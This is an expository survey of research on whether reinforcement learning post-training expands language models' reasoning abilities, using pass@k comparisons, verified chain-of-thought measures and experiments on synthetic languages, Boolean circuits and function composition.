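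The image experiment shows why. The network has to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd, and any even digit counts as a correct label for an even image. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the network starts with probabilities of 40% for "4", 10% for "6" and 50% for odd labels. Reinforcement learning samples from these probabilities and rewards both even labels, so it tends towards 80% for "4" and 20% for "6". The KL divergence from the starting distribution is then 0.69. Training the network on a teacher's labels that mark every such image as "6" would also produce perfect accuracy, but at a KL divergence of 2.30.

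Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding a model's wrong samples gives the distribution closest to the model's original one, in KL divergence, among all those that are always correct. Under simplifying assumptions, they also prove that the usual method of reinforcement learning converges to the successful model closest to the original, among those the network can represent. They call this tendency RL's Razor.

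Another experiment tested whether the effect comes from sampling or from the penalty on wrong answers. An algorithm that samples from the model but ignores its wrong answers behaved like GRPO. One that penalises wrong answers but takes all its examples from outside the model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Learning from the model's own samples was therefore the important factor.

This makes a familiar method more likely to survive training than an unfamiliar one that also solves the problem. It does not rule out unfamiliar methods, because the theorem is about the choice among models that succeed. If only an unfamiliar method works, even the successful model closest to the base model has to use it. Shenfeld and colleagues tested fairly small models and say they do not know whether the pattern holds for the largest ones.

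### Measuring reach with pass@k

To find out whether reinforcement learning has brought new problems within reach, researchers give the base model and the trained model the same problems and let each try many times. They then compare the two on pass@k. Drawing exactly $k$ attempts per problem gives a noisy result, so Yue and colleagues use a standard estimator from research on code generation. They draw $n$ attempts, with $n \ge k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

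$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\,1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,\right]$$

The estimate of pass@$k$ for a problem is 1 minus the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no correct one. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, there are 70 ways to choose 4 attempts, and 15 of these contain no correct attempt. The estimate of pass@4 is therefore 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

The estimator loses its advantage when $k$ equals $n$, because there is only one possible set of $k$ samples. Yue and colleagues set $n$ to the largest $k$ on each curve, so each curve is least reliable at its right-hand end. If a curve ends at $k = 1{,}024$, a problem that the model solves once in 1,024 attempts on average has a 63% chance of counting as solved at that point.

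A trained model can score much higher than its base model at $k = 1$ and still score lower at large $k$. For example, a trained model that always solves 60% of the problems in a test and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 60% for every $k$. If its base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of 80% of the problems, and never solves the rest, the base model's pass@k is $0.8\,(1 - 0.98^k)$. The base model scores 1.6% at $k = 1$, overtakes the trained model at $k = 69$, and almost reaches 80% by $k = 256$. The trained model is better for getting a single answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems with enough attempts.

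### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues found such crossings in nearly every comparison they made. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that an open project had trained using GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They later added two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The tests ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

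The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, where the starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

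They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The percentages below come from the GRPO run:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
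| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By the end, the model's success rate on a single attempt at an unseen problem had nearly tripled, but it could solve about 43 fewer of the 821 problems within 256 attempts. In a comparison of six algorithms, however, Reinforce++ solved slightly more problems than the base model within 256 attempts on both sets, though only about five more on the unseen set.

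The trained models mostly solved a subset of the problems the base models could solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. Yue and colleagues also give an example list of programming problems, of which the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model had missed.

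Several changes to the training or the sampling did little to help the trained model at large $k$. Drawing 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of the trained model's sampling until it matched the base model's, and the base model still scored higher at large $k$.

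Imitating a stronger model did help. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat the original at every $k$. The examples supplied methods that the original had little chance of finding by sampling.

### Whether the base model already has the reasoning

From these results Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning paths are already present in the base models. Part of their evidence is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts a text:

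$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right)^{-1/T}$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $o$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and higher values mean the text was less predictable. For two AIME problems, the researchers measured the base model's perplexity on 16 responses from the trained model. The values matched those of the base model's more typical responses, so the trained model's text was quite ordinary for the base model.

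Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is an average, so over a long text it can hide a rare step. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and a perplexity of 1.5. If five of its tokens each had a probability of one in 10,000, the perplexity would rise only to about 1.57, but the base model would produce all five at the right points only about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Low perplexity shows that the base model was likely to produce most of the text, but a new idea might need only a few tokens.

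The sampling method also excludes some rare steps. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that lets a model choose only among its most likely tokens, which together make up 95% of the probability. A solution that needs a token outside this group will not appear, however many attempts the model makes. They applied the same setting to both models, but their tests still cannot show everything the base model is able to write.

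### Problems gained and lost

Pass@k is an average, so it can hide newly solved questions if the model stops solving equally many others. Wu and colleagues counted a question as gained if the trained model solved it at least once and the starting model never did, and as lost in the opposite case.

| Trained model | Attempts per question | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
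| Skywork-OR1-7B | 8,192 (mathematics) or 2,048 (other) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 4,096 or 1,024 | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 4,096 or 1,024 | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 256 (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

In all four rows, losses exceed gains, but both are small compared with the number of questions that both models solve. Chance contributes to both. If each of two models solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, and each gets 8,192 attempts, the question has a 23% chance of counting as lost and the same chance of counting as gained. If training made no real difference, losses and gains should be about equal. A split as uneven as Skywork-OR1-7B's 86 losses to 26 gains would then be extremely unlikely, but one at least as uneven as Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B's 23 to 16 would happen about a third of the time. The evidence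 for a real loss is therefore strong for the first model and weak for the second.

Wu and colleagues also followed one training run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a set of olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 and lost 22 after 30 steps. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

The ideal update makes every correct response more likely, so it cannot explain such losses. A more plausible cause is that real training shares one set of parameters among all problems. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, about 96% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. Those groups do not reinforce the rare solution, while successes on other problems keep changing the parameters that produce it. This would also explain why pass@256 fell even on the training problems in Yue and colleagues' run.

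### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can also get a problem right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries. If much of base models' success at large $k$ comes from lucky guesses, the crossing curves are weak evidence of what those models can work out.

Yue and colleagues read some of the models' reasoning to check whether it was sound. Among the school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. On the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved, the base model had a sound solution for 5 out of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 out of 6. These checks support their conclusion, but the AIME check covered very few problems.

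It can also be hard to decide whether reasoning is sound. Yue and colleagues present a base model's solution to a problem about 900 residents of a town as an example of correct reasoning. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The final answer of 73 is right only because the two errors happen to cancel. The model's last method is valid, though, so whether a reader accepts the solution may depend on how strict they are.

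Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. A problem counts as solved only if at least one of the $K$ attempts has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought. To check so many chains of thought, they used another reasoning model, with 8 billion parameters. They ran it several times on each chain and computed results under three rules, which counted a chain as correct if any, most or all of the checks rated it correct.

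On ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-32B, the model trained from it, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter measure, DAPO-32B stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $K$ up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised the answers.

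The result depends on the benchmark. On two easier sets, the base model could solve most problems properly if it had enough attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva contains many physics questions.

The judge, a reasoning model, may approve long, explicit workings more readily than a base model's shorter ones. Wen and colleagues read cases in which the base model had the right answer but no approved reasoning, and they agreed with the judge's objections, so the judge alone is unlikely to have created the gap. A model that produces no sound solution in 1,024 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 0.3%, so a gap at 1,024 attempts does not mean that the base model could never solve the problem.

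Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning if the model already has some grasp of logic from pretraining. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the other half use unsound reasoning and are right 20% of the time. Under GRPO, the average advantage is about +0.7 for a sound attempt and −0.7 for an unsound one, so training favours sound reasoning. This is a real improvement, but it relies on a distinction the base model can already make.

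### Programming results that disagree

Lucky guesses matter much less in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. Wen and colleagues compared a trained model, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, with its starting model on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. The trained model scored higher on most versions, even at large $K$. They report a similar lead for Skywork-OR1 on version 6.

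For Skywork-OR1-7B on that same version, Wu and colleagues found the opposite. With 2,048 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 64.1% and the trained model 62.6%. This is a net difference of two problems out of 131, because the trained model lost four and gained two. Wen and colleagues also used fewer attempts, stopping at 1,024. Neither result is strong enough to show that reinforcement learning widened or narrowed the range of programming problems the model can solve.

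Both studies also started with a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so it may have already learned methods that DeepSeek-R1 developed through reinforcement learning. If further training adds little to that model, this is not evidence about whether DeepSeek-R1's own reinforcement learning added something.

### Longer training and random rewards

Another reply is that most experiments stop too early or use the wrong problems. ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, makes this argument. According to Wu and colleagues, its researchers suspect that earlier studies relied too much on mathematics, which base models may already have practised heavily. The ProRL researchers controlled the randomness of the model's outputs so that it would not settle on a few answers too soon. They report large gains at high $k$ on some puzzles where the base model had done badly.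 The puzzles come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of tasks that a program can generate and check.

Such gains need careful interpretation because a base model can fail for trivial reasons. In one Reasoning Gym task, the checker accepted only the prime factors of a number, but the base model often repeated the question, as in "561 = 3 × 11 × 17". In another, it wrote a palindrome with spaces between the letters. Wu and colleagues adjusted their checks to accept such answers. Otherwise, a model that had learned only the right format would seem to have learned to factorise numbers.

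They also tested the ProRL model on mathematics. Its accuracy on a single attempt, averaged over five benchmarks, rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. Its answers became less varied, going from the equivalent of about 3.7 equally likely answers per question to 1.9, even though its wording became more varied, with each next token less predictable. An unusual-looking chain of thought is therefore not in itself a sign of wider exploration.

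*Spurious Rewards*, another 2025 study that Wu and colleagues mention, reports that some models improved even when the rewards were random or otherwise unrelated to correctness. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right. Averaged over many attempts, it should not push the model in any particular direction, so the improvement probably comes from some side effect of the algorithm, such as the clipping rule. Whatever the cause, those models cannot have learned any mathematics from the reward, so they must have already had the ability that the training brought out.

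The finding means that a higher score after reinforcement learning is weak evidence of new knowledge unless researchers also report results from training with a meaningless reward. It applies only to some models, and it does not show that correct rewards add nothing.

### Help from a stronger model

If a model learns nothing from a group of failed attempts, one remedy is to show it a few solutions first. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried this with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They let each model attempt every training problem up to 256 times, repeated this with three random seeds, and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took.

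Cai and colleagues then chose 10 problems that the model could barely solve and 10 that were just too hard for it, and a stronger model wrote detailed solutions to them. The smaller model first imitated these solutions and then practised with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times, measuring again at the start of each round which problems the model could solve.

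On average, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base model, while ordinary GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Each model thus solved new problems within 256 attempts.

The teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, so the gain did not come from trial and error alone. Each model received at most 60 of these solutions, but Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model can expand the range of problems a smaller model can solve. The main comparison includes no model that received the teacher's solutions without the later reinforcement learning, so it does not separate the effects of the two. The study does show that reinforcement learning can build on a method once the model has a reasonable chance of using it.

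Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, use no teacher and at first train only on the model's wrong responses. This early phase makes those responses less likely, without showing the model the question during the update. The method then switches to ordinary reinforcement learning. After 20 steps of the early phase, one model wrote about 6.5 times as many passages reflecting on its own work. The full method reached a higher pass@k than GRPO. It therefore makes better use of what the model has, but we can't tell from a comparison with GRPO whether the model went beyond its base.

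### What pass@k leaves out

These experiments suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning on small and medium-sized models mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. The best evidence that it also adds new abilities comes from hard problems where the reasoning was checked and from puzzles that the base model had rarely practised. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the cost of training, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would eventually surpass the base model.

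Pass@k tests compare a trained model with its base model, not with human writing, so a gain on pass@k, even if measured perfectly, does not by itself show that the model has knowledge missing from human writing. For example, a trained model may solve an AIME problem that its base model never solves, but people wrote the problem and published solutions to it, and the model's solution may be one of those.

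The lack of a gain also doesn't rule out knowledge that is not in human writing. In 10,000 attempts, a program that only imitated human Go players would probably have played even move 37 at least once, although nothing in its training would have favored it. Similarly, a base model might write a useful idea that no person has written down once in a thousand attempts. Reinforcement learning could make that idea the model's usual approach, but pass@k at 10,000 attempts would barely change, because the base model would almost certainly have produced the idea at least once in that many attempts.

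The difference between reliability and new ability also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. Suppose a proof needs 200 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It would complete the whole proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the rate to 99.9% per step, the model completes the proof 82% of the time. Training has only sharpened steps that were already easy for the base model, but the trained model can now usually complete a proof that the base model practically never could. Most of the benchmarks in these studies have short solutions, so they provide little evidence about such cases.

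Benchmarks with known answers also cannot reveal a new result, because somebody already knew each answer. Researchers rarely know what text a base model was trained on. As Wen and colleagues point out, when Qwen2.5-32B eventually solves an old competition problem, it may have reached the answer by reasoning or recalled it from its training data. Researchers can rule out recall by creating all the training data used before reinforcement learning themselves, for example from made-up rules for rewriting strings of symbols.

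## Training experiments in which the earlier data is known

A base model trained on web text may fail a problem a thousand times, then solve it after reinforcement learning. The method it used may have been missing from the training text, or it may have occurred there a few times, which left the base model with a small chance of using it. Researchers can tell which if they generate all the training text with a program, because they then know every kind of step in it.

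Experiments with known training data still need sampling tests such as pass@k, because networks generalise and may produce a step that never occurred in the training text. Researchers can check the data for examples the model could have copied, but they have to sample from the model to see whether it could produce the step without them.

### A language of 20 letters

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a small transformer only on a made-up language. The language has 20 letters. Each letter has one to three rules, and each rule expands the letter into a particular string of two to six letters. Each rule also works in reverse, contracting the string into the letter.

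A program made the pretraining text by starting from a random word, applying 5 to 50 rules one at a time, and recording each step as the old word, the action and the new word. It picked the rules at random, so the text contains correct steps but no attempts to reach a goal.

For the reinforcement learning stage, the researchers took a single letter, expanded it several times into a longer word, and asked the model to get back to the letter. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it ended with that letter and each line began with the word that ended the line before. Otherwise it earned 0. The checker did not test whether the steps followed the rules.

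The model could write at most 256 tokens. On the easiest of the five levels, that is enough room to apply one rule per line. On the other four levels such a solution is too long, so the model has to do more in a line. Suppose that *d* can expand into *ba*, and *a* into *de*. The model's contractions then fall into four types:

| Type | Example | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | *bae* → *de* | one rule |
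| Macro | *bae* → *a* | two rules in sequence (*bae* → *de* → *a*) on one line |
| Parallel | *baqba* → *dqd* | two separate uses of a rule on one line |
| Spurious | *bae* → *q* | none |

The pretraining text contains only primitive steps, so the model had no macro or parallel steps to imitate.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 14 of 80 test problems (17.5%) with 1,024 attempts per problem. Each difficulty level had 16 problems, and the model solved none of the 32 on the two hardest levels. That is a small number of problems, but the model made 32,768 attempts at them, so its average success rate on them was probably below one in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems on both of those levels with only 16 attempts per problem.

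### From single rules to shortcuts

Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step against the rules, so they could follow how the model changed. It first became better at primitive contractions. Macro and parallel steps came later, and the model then reused the ones that worked until it had a stable set.

GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes, so the model must have written its first macro steps by accident, for example by skipping a line. During training, it chose each token from its five most likely ones, so even these accidents were made of tokens that it ranked fairly high. One such accident helps on a problem that is one line too long, but the model needs several in the same attempt if the problem is four lines too long.

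A calculation with round numbers shows how practice on easier problems can bring a hard one within reach. Suppose a solution needs three steps, and the model gets each one right 1% of the time, independently of the others. It completes all three about once in a million attempts. But some easier problems may need only one of the steps, and a group of 16 attempts at one of those has a 15% chance of containing a success. Training can start there and raise each step to, say, 90%:

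| Steps raised from 1% to 90% | Chance of the whole solution | Chance of a success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0001% | 0.0016% |
| one | 0.009% | 0.14% |
| two | 0.81% | 12% |
| all three | 73% | over 99.99% |

By the end, the model solves the hard problem about 73% of the time, and training never depended on the one-in-a-million event. The calculation assumes that a step learned on an easy problem works equally well in a hard one. If each step worked only half the time in the hard problem, the whole solution would succeed in 12.5% of attempts.

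In the made-up language, this process also depended on the pretraining text. The program that generated the text gave contractions extra weight. If a word allowed three expansions and one contraction, the contraction had a 25% chance of being the next step at a weight of 1, and a 57% chance at the usual weight of 4. At high weights, contractions often followed one another, as they do in a solution. Models pretrained at low weights never reliably developed macro or parallel steps.

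As a control, the researchers made text with about as many contractions as the text made at a weight of 2, but fewer in a row. The model trained on it did about as badly as one pretrained on text made at a weight of 1. So the macro steps were new, but the habit of contracting several times in a row came from the data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that, in another artificial task with known data, skills carried over to a new context during reinforcement learning only if pretraining had included at least a little of that context.

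### What failed attempts contribute

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model by rejection fine-tuning (RFT), in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns to imitate only its successful attempts. RFT used the same problems, groups of four attempts and KL penalty as GRPO. The model improved early and then stopped improving. It tried plenty of unusual steps, but many were spurious.

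The researchers explain the difference with a short derivation. Take a group of $G$ attempts at one problem, of which $n$ succeed. Suppose that some feature, such as a particular useless step, appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. The rewards are 1 and 0, so their mean is $n/G$ and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{n(G-n)}/G$. GRPO's advantages for a success and a failure are therefore

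$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{G-n}{n}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{n}{G-n}}$$

Adding up the advantages of all the attempts that contain the feature gives

$$k^+A^+ + k^-A^- = \sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

The square root is positive, so the sign depends on the bracket, which is the share of successes that have the feature minus the share of failures that have it. GRPO therefore makes the feature more likely if it is more common among successes than among failures, and less likely if the reverse is true.

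With two successes in eight attempts, the advantages are again +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If a useless step appears in one success and five failures, its total is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.15, and GRPO makes the step less likely. RFT trains only on the two successes, one of which contains the step, so the model learns to copy it along with everything else. A macro step that appears in both successes and no failures gets +3.46 from GRPO. A step that appears in half of each gets zero, so GRPO removes steps that tend to accompany failure but not steps that are merely pointless.

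With unlimited samples and very small updates, RFT would push the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning. A step that doesn't affect success would be as common in the accepted attempts as in all attempts, so copying the accepted ones wouldn't make it more or less common. In small groups, though, some accepted attempts contain useless steps by chance, and RFT copies them round after round. In the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, ignoring wrong answers made little difference to how much a model forgot. Wrong answers may affect what a model learns more than how much it forgets.

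The derivation leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and it cannot fully explain why the steps were valid. The checker did not test whether steps followed the rules, so the model could have jumped from the starting word to the target letter in one made-up line. This would have earned the reward every time, and GRPO would have strongly reinforced it. The trained model still relied on valid steps, presumably because a network that has seen only single-rule steps almost never tries such a jump.

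### Shortcuts in a web-trained model

A macro step in this language is always the same string of letters, so the model could have memorised a list of them. To test for something more general, Abdulsalam and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a language model about 100 times larger, and Boolean circuits, which are lists of logic gates that combine true-or-false inputs. The gate $\oplus$ (exclusive or) outputs "true" only when exactly one of its two inputs is true. $B \oplus B$ is therefore always false, so $A \oplus (B \oplus B)$ equals $A$. A model that removes one gate at a time needs two lines to simplify this circuit, while a macro step does it in one.

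The researchers gave the gates meaningless names and first fine-tuned the model on examples that remove a single gate per line. They then used GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens and a reward for the final answer only. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 test circuits that fit within the limit, but it rarely solved circuits that were one to four lines too long, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits that were one, two, three and four lines too long, respectively. Each of these solutions used at least one valid macro step, and every line was correct by the rules of Boolean algebra.

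| Macro step | Needed during GRPO | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| $X \oplus (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | yes | 20 of 20 |
| $X \wedge (Y \oplus \neg Y) \to X$ | yes | 22 of 22 |
| $X \vee (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | no | 7 of 9 |
| $(X \wedge Y) \vee X \to X$ | no | 0 of 11 |

($\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ "or" and $\neg$ "not".) The variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model must have learned the operations rather than particular strings. It also extended them to a third simplification that neither the examples nor the GRPO problems required. In all three, part of the expression is always true or always false and can be dropped. The model never found the fourth simplification, which works differently.

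This test lacks some of the advantage of known data because Qwen3-4B was trained on web text, and any logic textbook contains all four simplifications. The meaningless names make the simplifications harder to recall, but a model that works out which name behaves like "exclusive or" could use what it learned from that text. The experiment shows that the mechanism also occurs in a large pretrained model, but the experiment with the made-up language gives better evidence that the steps were missing from the training text.

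### Composing functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught 25 functions with meaningless names to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a web-trained model. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". The model first solved problems with the functions' code in the prompt. The researchers then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on its correct answers, so it had to memorise what each function does.

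In the next stage, the researchers gave the model only the functions' names. A level 1 problem applies one function, a level 2 problem nests two, as in func_2(func_16(x)), and so on. The researchers trained the model on one set of functions and tested it on compositions of the others, which had appeared only individually in its training.

Reinforcement learning on level 1 problems brought accuracy to about 90% at level 1, but left it below 25% at level 2 and near zero at higher levels. With reinforcement learning on level 2 problems, accuracy reached 64% at level 2 and 27% at level 3, although the training included no problems that nested three functions. RFT on the same level 2 problems reached 15% at level 2 and never exceeded 2.6% at level 3.

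Yuan and colleagues compared the pass@k results of the starting model with those of a model trained on a mix of level 1 and level 2 problems. On levels 1 and 2, the gap shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found on public benchmarks. At level 5, it grew from 4 points with a single attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that such gains don't show up on public benchmarks because base models can already solve most of the problems, so reinforcement learning provides little incentive to learn a new skill.

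The ability to compose also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had practised simple Countdown problems solved 17% of the three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions, with no further Countdown practice, it solved 35%. A model that had the string training but no Countdown practice failed completely.

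Compositions of these 25 functions were certainly new to the model, but Abdulsalam and colleagues object that a web-trained model may already know how to compose functions. Nested function calls are common in program code, and Llama was trained on a lot of it. Yuan and colleagues recorded errors that partly support this objection. Before the second stage, more than half of the model's answers to level 3 problems ignored the nesting and dealt with only one function. The first stage had fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 examples with one function each. This may have taught the model to look for a single function, and reinforcement learning may have partly undone this.

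Other experiments support the more limited claim that models learn to combine skills only if training rewards combining them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), He, Li and colleagues trained models to insert and delete items in data structures. Training on single operations often made models better at those operations but helped little with sequences of them, while training on sequences helped with both. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning but struggled with problems that needed two skills at once.

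### Selection and refinement without new strategies

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from an experiment of similar design. They used arithmetic modulo 11, which has only the numbers 0 to 10, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols. In an evaluation problem, the model must find the result from a starting number and a list of operations. In an inversion problem, it must find the starting number from the result.

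The researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions to problems with two to five operations. One version saw only forward solutions, which go through the operations in order. This is easy for evaluation problems, but for inversion problems the model has to carry an unknown $x$ through every operation and then solve an equation. Another version saw only backward solutions, which undo the operations from the end, and a third saw both kinds. All three then practised on problems with six to nine operations, using GRPO. The table gives their accuracy (%) on such problems before and after GRPO:

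| Solutions in the examples | Evaluation, before | Evaluation, after | Inversion, before | Inversion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 | 99.3 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | 11.9 | 11.6 | 38.9 | 96.0 |
| Both | 64.3 | 97.1 | 27.1 | 94.1 |

The model with both strategies learned within about 40 training steps which one to use for each problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection. The backward-only model became much more accurate on inversion problems, which they call strategy improvement. But neither of the models with one strategy discovered the other. On problems that required the missing strategy, both stayed close to 9% accuracy, which is what guessing among 11 symbols would give.

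In another test, the researchers chained small problems together so that each answer fed into the next problem. GRPO on chains of three to five problems produced large gains if the fine-tuning examples had included chains of two. Without those examples, it produced no gains, even though the model could solve the individual problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

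The most likely explanation is the length of the compositions each model first practised on. Yuan and colleagues began with the shortest possible composition, two nested functions, and their starting model could often solve such problems if it had enough attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with at least three parts. A model that gets each link between parts right 5% of the time would complete a two-part chain once in 20 attempts, but a five-part chain only about once in 160,000. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this explanation directly with three small language models. Models that performed every single step reliably could still fail to improve if none of their attempts during training contained a complete solution. Giving them a modest number of worked compositions fixed this. In the made-up language of Abdulsalam and colleagues, the levels gave similar help by moving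 from easier problems to harder ones.

Guessing probably made the modular arithmetic results worse. With 11 possible answers, guessing produces at least one correct answer in 53% of groups of eight attempts, and GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the correct guess. A rare attempt that used a better method would have had to compete with these lucky guesses. In the task of Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, guessing hardly ever produces the right output string.

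The size of the change also matters. A macro step leaves one line out of a familiar solution, and each omitted line saves space. But to switch from forward to backward reasoning, a model has to change its whole approach at once, because a solution that undoes half the operations and then makes a mistake earns no reward.

Training settings may also be part of the explanation. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ and trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). Yuan and colleagues used no penalty, and Abdulsalam and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, ideal training could still turn a one-in-a-million solution into the usual one, so the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made little difference at their usual learning rate, but they did not try a weaker penalty.

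The disagreement is partly about terms, since Krishnamurthy and colleagues classify learning to combine skills as strategy improvement, while Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill. The results conflict less than the conclusions. In all these experiments, reinforcement learning built on steps that the model had already learned, and it failed when the model had almost no chance of combining them successfully. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that the same reinforcement learning data had different effects depending on the earlier fine-tuning. The trained model kept its lead over the starting model at up to 512 attempts after fine-tuning on single skills, but the starting model caught up within 32 attempts after fine-tuning on complete solutions.

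### Whether a shortcut is new knowledge

One can argue that a macro step adds no knowledge, because every valid macro step can be broken down into rules from the pretraining text. Anyone who knows that *ba* contracts to *d* and *de* to *a* can work out that *bae* contracts to *a*. On this view, the model has learned to skip intermediate steps and has gained only speed.

This argument is hard to accept because it applies to nearly all of mathematics. A proof is a chain of permitted steps from accepted axioms, so if whatever follows from known rules is already known, no theorem has ever been new. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare macro steps to lemmas, which are intermediate results that mathematicians prove once and then use in a single step. The rules also don't show which combinations are worth remembering. The language in their experiments has 38 rules and about 200 ways to nest one rule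 inside another, with many more for longer chains, and the model learned from rewards which combinations help.

Whether macro steps count as new knowledge therefore depends on the test. They are new in the sense that they were absent from the model's earlier training data, and also in the sense that, on the hardest levels, the base model could not produce a working solution in any practical number of attempts. But a person can understand each one once someone writes out the missing lines. Longer steps would be harder to understand, since a single step that replaced a thousand rules would be just as valid but very laborious to check.

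Abdulsalam and colleagues counted a step as valid only if it could be broken down into known rules and called everything else spurious, so their experiment could not have revealed knowledge that doesn't follow from those rules. That standard is right for mathematics and logic. In chemistry or medicine, though, a model might learn from rewards that some treatment works even if nothing in its training text implies it, and no experiment with a closed set of rules can show whether that happens.

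## Comparing internal representations before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers can also compare a trained model's internal activations with those of its base model, whereas sampling tests and experiments with known data use only the text a model writes. If reinforcement learning adds a concept, the trained model's activations should contain a direction with no counterpart in the base model. If it only makes better use of concepts the base model already had, both models should contain the same directions, but these should affect the text differently.

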